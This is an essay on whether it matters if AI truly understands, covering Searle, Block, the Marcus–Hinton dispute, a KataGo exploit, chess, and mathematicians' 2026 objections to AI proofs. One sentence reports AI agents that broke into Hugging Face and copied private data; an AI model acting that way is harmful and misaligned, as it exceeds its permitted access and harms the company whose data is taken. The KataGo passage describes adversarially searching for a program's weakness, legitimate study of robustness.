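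The main reply is that the man, the rulebook and his notes together understand Chinese, though the man alone doesn't, just as a Chinese speaker understands it though no single neuron in her brain does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese. His critics say that the man's head would then contain a second system, which would understand Chinese even if he didn't. No experiment could settle the dispute, because Searle and his critics agree about everything the room does.

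For the same reason, the Chinese room is not an argument against the twenty-year forecast, because Searle assumes that the room's answers are perfect. If the room gave perfect legal advice at a low price, lawyers would lose work whether or not anything in it understood the law.

Searle also argued that a computer that simulates thought doesn't think, just as one that simulates a storm doesn't make anyone wet. Whether the comparison is fair depends on the activity. Rapaport points out that a computer programmed to write music in the style of Bach really does write music. Likewise, a correct proof from a machine is a real proof.

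### A machine that looks everything up

Ned Block, another philosopher, described a different machine in 1981, one that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whatever the interrogator types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would do well in Turing's game, but all the intelligence would belong to the people who wrote the conversations. Two systems could therefore behave identically even though only one was intelligent.

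Turing had considered a much cruder trick, a recording of someone reading a sonnet, and thought questions would expose it. Examiners use oral exams to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". But Block's table would also contain good answers to follow-up questions.

The main response is that nobody could build the table. Suppose the interrogator has 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn and the conversation lasts twenty turns. The number of possible conversations is

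1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰

or about ten billion times the number of atoms in the Earth. GPT-4 had about a trillion connections, by Hinton's estimate, so it must produce its answers from something vastly more compact than a table. Block can accept all this, because he was only arguing that intelligence can't be *defined* as behaviour, and for that an imaginary machine is enough. For real machines, good answers to a wide range of new questions are still strong evidence that the machine isn't looking them up. The evidence is weaker if the questions are common ones, since a model may remember some answers and work out others.

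### Marcus's reply to Hinton

Gary Marcus has argued with Hinton about this for years. His objection matters more to the forecast than Searle's or Block's because it implies that models will fail. In *New interview with Geoff Hinton*, Marcus says that two things can produce similar outputs by different means. He thinks a language model "effectively memorizes the entire internet", whereas a person builds a mental model from experience of the world.

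Block's table shows that Marcus is right about outputs. But a different mechanism doesn't prove a lack of understanding either. Rapaport quotes a thought experiment about visitors from space who impress us with their mathematics and poetry, then turn out to have only a mixture of gases inside them. It would be strange to conclude from this that they had never had a thought.

A model also can't store all the text it is trained on. A model with a trillion connections takes up about two terabytes, at two bytes per connection. Yann LeCun estimated that a large model is trained on 90 terabytes of text. If ordinary compression shrank that to a fifth, or 18 terabytes, the model would have room for about a ninth of it word for word, even if it stored nothing else. A ninth is still a lot of text, so Marcus could be partly right.

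When people point to models' mistakes, Hinton answers that humans also make things up "all the time" and we don't conclude that they understand nothing. Marcus transcribes this argument in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument* and calls it misguided. Hinton is right that mistakes alone prove little, but the circumstances in which a system makes them matter a great deal. Marcus says in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* that models come close to intelligence when what they need to say resembles text that people have already written. If so, they should do badly when it doesn't. Researchers can test that, and the results so far are mixed. AI has proved famous theorems that nobody had proved before, but models have also mistaken unfamiliar games for Tetris.

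### Where only performance counts

The argument that the question will stop mattering is right about competition at work. An employer choosing between a translator and a program will compare quality, price and reliability. If the program is better on all three, the employer will choose it despite any doubts about whether it understands the text. The question is also irrelevant to many dangers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face copied private data, and the harm to the company didn't depend on whether they had truly planned it.

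The mathematician Timothy Gowers has seen something like this happen to his own research. His group in Cambridge was trying to make computers prove interesting theorems by working out how people prove them. Language models learned to do this without any such insights, and Gowers (2026) writes in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* that one of the main reasons for the project has disappeared. He still thinks it is worth finding out how people find proofs, and the question remains just as interesting to anyone who wants to understand people.

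### Where the process still matters

How a system works matters most in situations unlike those in its tests. Two hypothetical systems might both get 95% of familiar cases right, while on unfamiliar cases one gets 93% right and the other only 50%.

| Share of cases that are unfamiliar | Accuracy of the system that generalises | Accuracy of the system that relies on familiar patterns |
|---|---|---|
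| None | 95% | 95% |
| 10% | 94.8% | 90.5% |
| 40% | 94.2% | 77% |

Two AI systems could perform identically on any test made up of familiar cases, but someone who knew how they worked could say which was safer to use in a new setting.

A person has already beaten a top Go program by exploiting a weakness that its excellent results against people hadn't revealed, although Hinton said in May that nobody would ever beat machines at chess or Go again. In February 2023 the Financial Times reported that Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, had won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program far better than any professional. Researchers had used another program to search for a weakness and found one that Pelrine could exploit without a computer's help. He slowly surrounded a group of KataGo's stones while playing distracting moves elsewhere on the board, and KataGo didn't defend them even when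 the loop was almost closed. A human player would easily have seen the danger.

Someone who thinks the question is moot can reply that a machine with such a weakness hasn't yet outperformed people at everything. That is true, but it makes the argument much less useful, because nobody can test a machine on everything. We need some idea of how the machine works to judge whether it has overtaken us.

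Trust raises a similar problem. Mathematicians can run a proof through Lean and don't have to trust the model that wrote it, but a patient can't run a check of that kind before agreeing to an operation. A good record helps. If a system has given 300 right answers and no wrong ones, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about

3 ÷ 300 = 1%

but only for questions drawn from the same mix as those 300. For anything else, we need a reason to think that its method will still work.

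We usually ask people to explain their reasoning. According to Bumiller's *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*, Terence Tao is among those who want stronger oral defences in mathematics education. Such defences, like Turing's viva voce, make sense now that a student can get a proof from a machine. They work less well on the machine itself, because a model's account of how it reached an answer can be wrong even when the answer is right.

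Credit depends partly on what we want to reward. Anthropic named Claude as the author of its paper on the invariant subspace problem. Claude has earned that credit if we want to reward producing a correct result, but a correct result isn't enough if we want to reward insight or being answerable for mistakes.

Responsibility is an even clearer case. A court treats a driver who meant to hit someone very differently from one who had a seizure at the wheel, even if their cars moved in the same way.

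Moral standing depends on whether a thing can feel and has almost nothing to do with whether it outperforms people. Nobody feels sorry for a chess program that loses, but most of us think it is wrong to torture a mouse, which can't do any of the jobs that AI is learning to do. Whether a thing can feel is also a separate question from whether it can reason.

Turing answered doubts about machine feelings by saying that we can't be certain about other people's either, so we follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". This convention is hard to extend to language models because they learn from human writing, which is full of talk about feelings, and would probably produce such talk whether or not they felt anything. Marcus's complaint about mimicry is most convincing on this point.

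### What happened with chess

Goethe called chess a "touchstone of human intelligence", as Rapaport notes, and many AI researchers once agreed. After his first match against Deep Blue, in 1996, Garry Kasparov wrote in *Time* magazine that he had sensed a new kind of intelligence across the table. In his 2017 book *Deep Thinking*, he said that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way an alarm clock is. By then people knew much more about how Deep Blue worked. It relied largely on searching about 200 million positions a second, and many people had decided that chess required less thought than they used to believe.

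Few people still argue about whether chess computers think. Most people stopped treating chess as proof of thought, whereas Turing had expected them to accept that the machines were thinking. Players now use chess programs every day to prepare for games, and it makes no difference to them whether the programs understand their moves.

In 1997, it was worth knowing how Deep Blue won. It relied on fast search and on rules written specially for chess. Anyone who knew that could have guessed that the same methods would not soon succeed at Go, which has far more possible moves, let alone at law. Someone who looked only at the result could easily have expected machines to take over other kinds of thinking within a few years.

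### The Fields medallists' statement

The argument that the question will stop mattering suits chess, where the aim is to win, but mathematicians disagree about the aim of mathematics. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September 2026. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a statement, which Tao posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September.

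The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would discuss and simplify until they were fit for a student textbook. AI can now solve such a problem without anyone learning much from the solution. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the medallists, said that being dropped on the summit of Everest is very different from climbing it. OpenAI's 166-page paper has little of the explanation that mathematicians normally give, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*.

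The medallists object to the premise that what a system can do is all that matters, without claiming that AI doesn't truly reason. They want *people* to understand mathematics, so even a machine that understood it perfectly would disappoint them if it only gave answers.

This standard predates machines' success at meeting the old one, so they did not invent it in response. In 1994 William Thurston, another Fields medallist, wrote that the right question was how mathematicians advance human understanding rather than how they prove theorems (Collas, 2026, *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*).

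Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agreed with much of the statement but didn't sign it. He thinks some mathematicians seek understanding mainly to solve problems and others solve problems mainly to understand, and he doesn't want to tell either group it is wrong. An AI proof gives the problem-solvers much of what they want. But Gowers also agrees that people learn from attempting a proof, a benefit they don't get when a machine does the work for them. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, and he understood the topic much better when he later met it in class.

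Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies the medallists are criticising, is less worried. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he says that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, including one whose proof runs to thousands of pages, too many for any one person to absorb. He calls understanding a luxury "in some sense" and says that nobody misses the days before GPS, when finding your position at sea was a great scientific problem. The comparison fits an engineer who just needs a formula better than it fits people whose job is to understand why the formula is true.

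In the other response, M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, says that long before AI arrived, universities were rewarding mathematicians for the number of papers they published. He also questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proofs without getting better at understanding. If AI learns to explain its proofs well, much of the medallists' complaint will no longer apply, but people will still miss what they would have learned by finding the proofs themselves.

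Other fields may face the same choice. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) expects that fewer economists will carry the basic ideas of their subject in their heads once AI can give them the right answer. He finds this disturbing, though he also expects enormous benefits for economics.

### Why the dispute affects the date

The mootness argument applies only once machines outperform people at nearly everything, and the quality of their reasoning affects how soon that happens. If today's models really do depend too much on familiar patterns, they will take longer to overtake people in unfamiliar situations. Suppose there is an even chance that today's methods have a serious defect of this kind. Suppose also that machines have a 30% chance of overtaking people by 2046 if the defect is real and a 70% chance if it isn't. The overall chance is

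(0.5 × 30%) + (0.5 × 70%) = 50%

Learning whether the defect is real would move this forecast by 20 percentage points, up or down. These figures are invented, but anyone who thinks the defect would cause a long delay has good reason to care about the answer now.

If machines did overtake people by 2046, that would itself be evidence about the defect. On the same figures, the chance that today's methods had it would fall from 50% to

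(0.5 × 30%) ÷ 50% = 30%

The remaining 30% covers the case where the defect was real but researchers fixed it in time. Searle's question would then be as open as before, because his room gives perfect answers whether or not anything in it understands Chinese.
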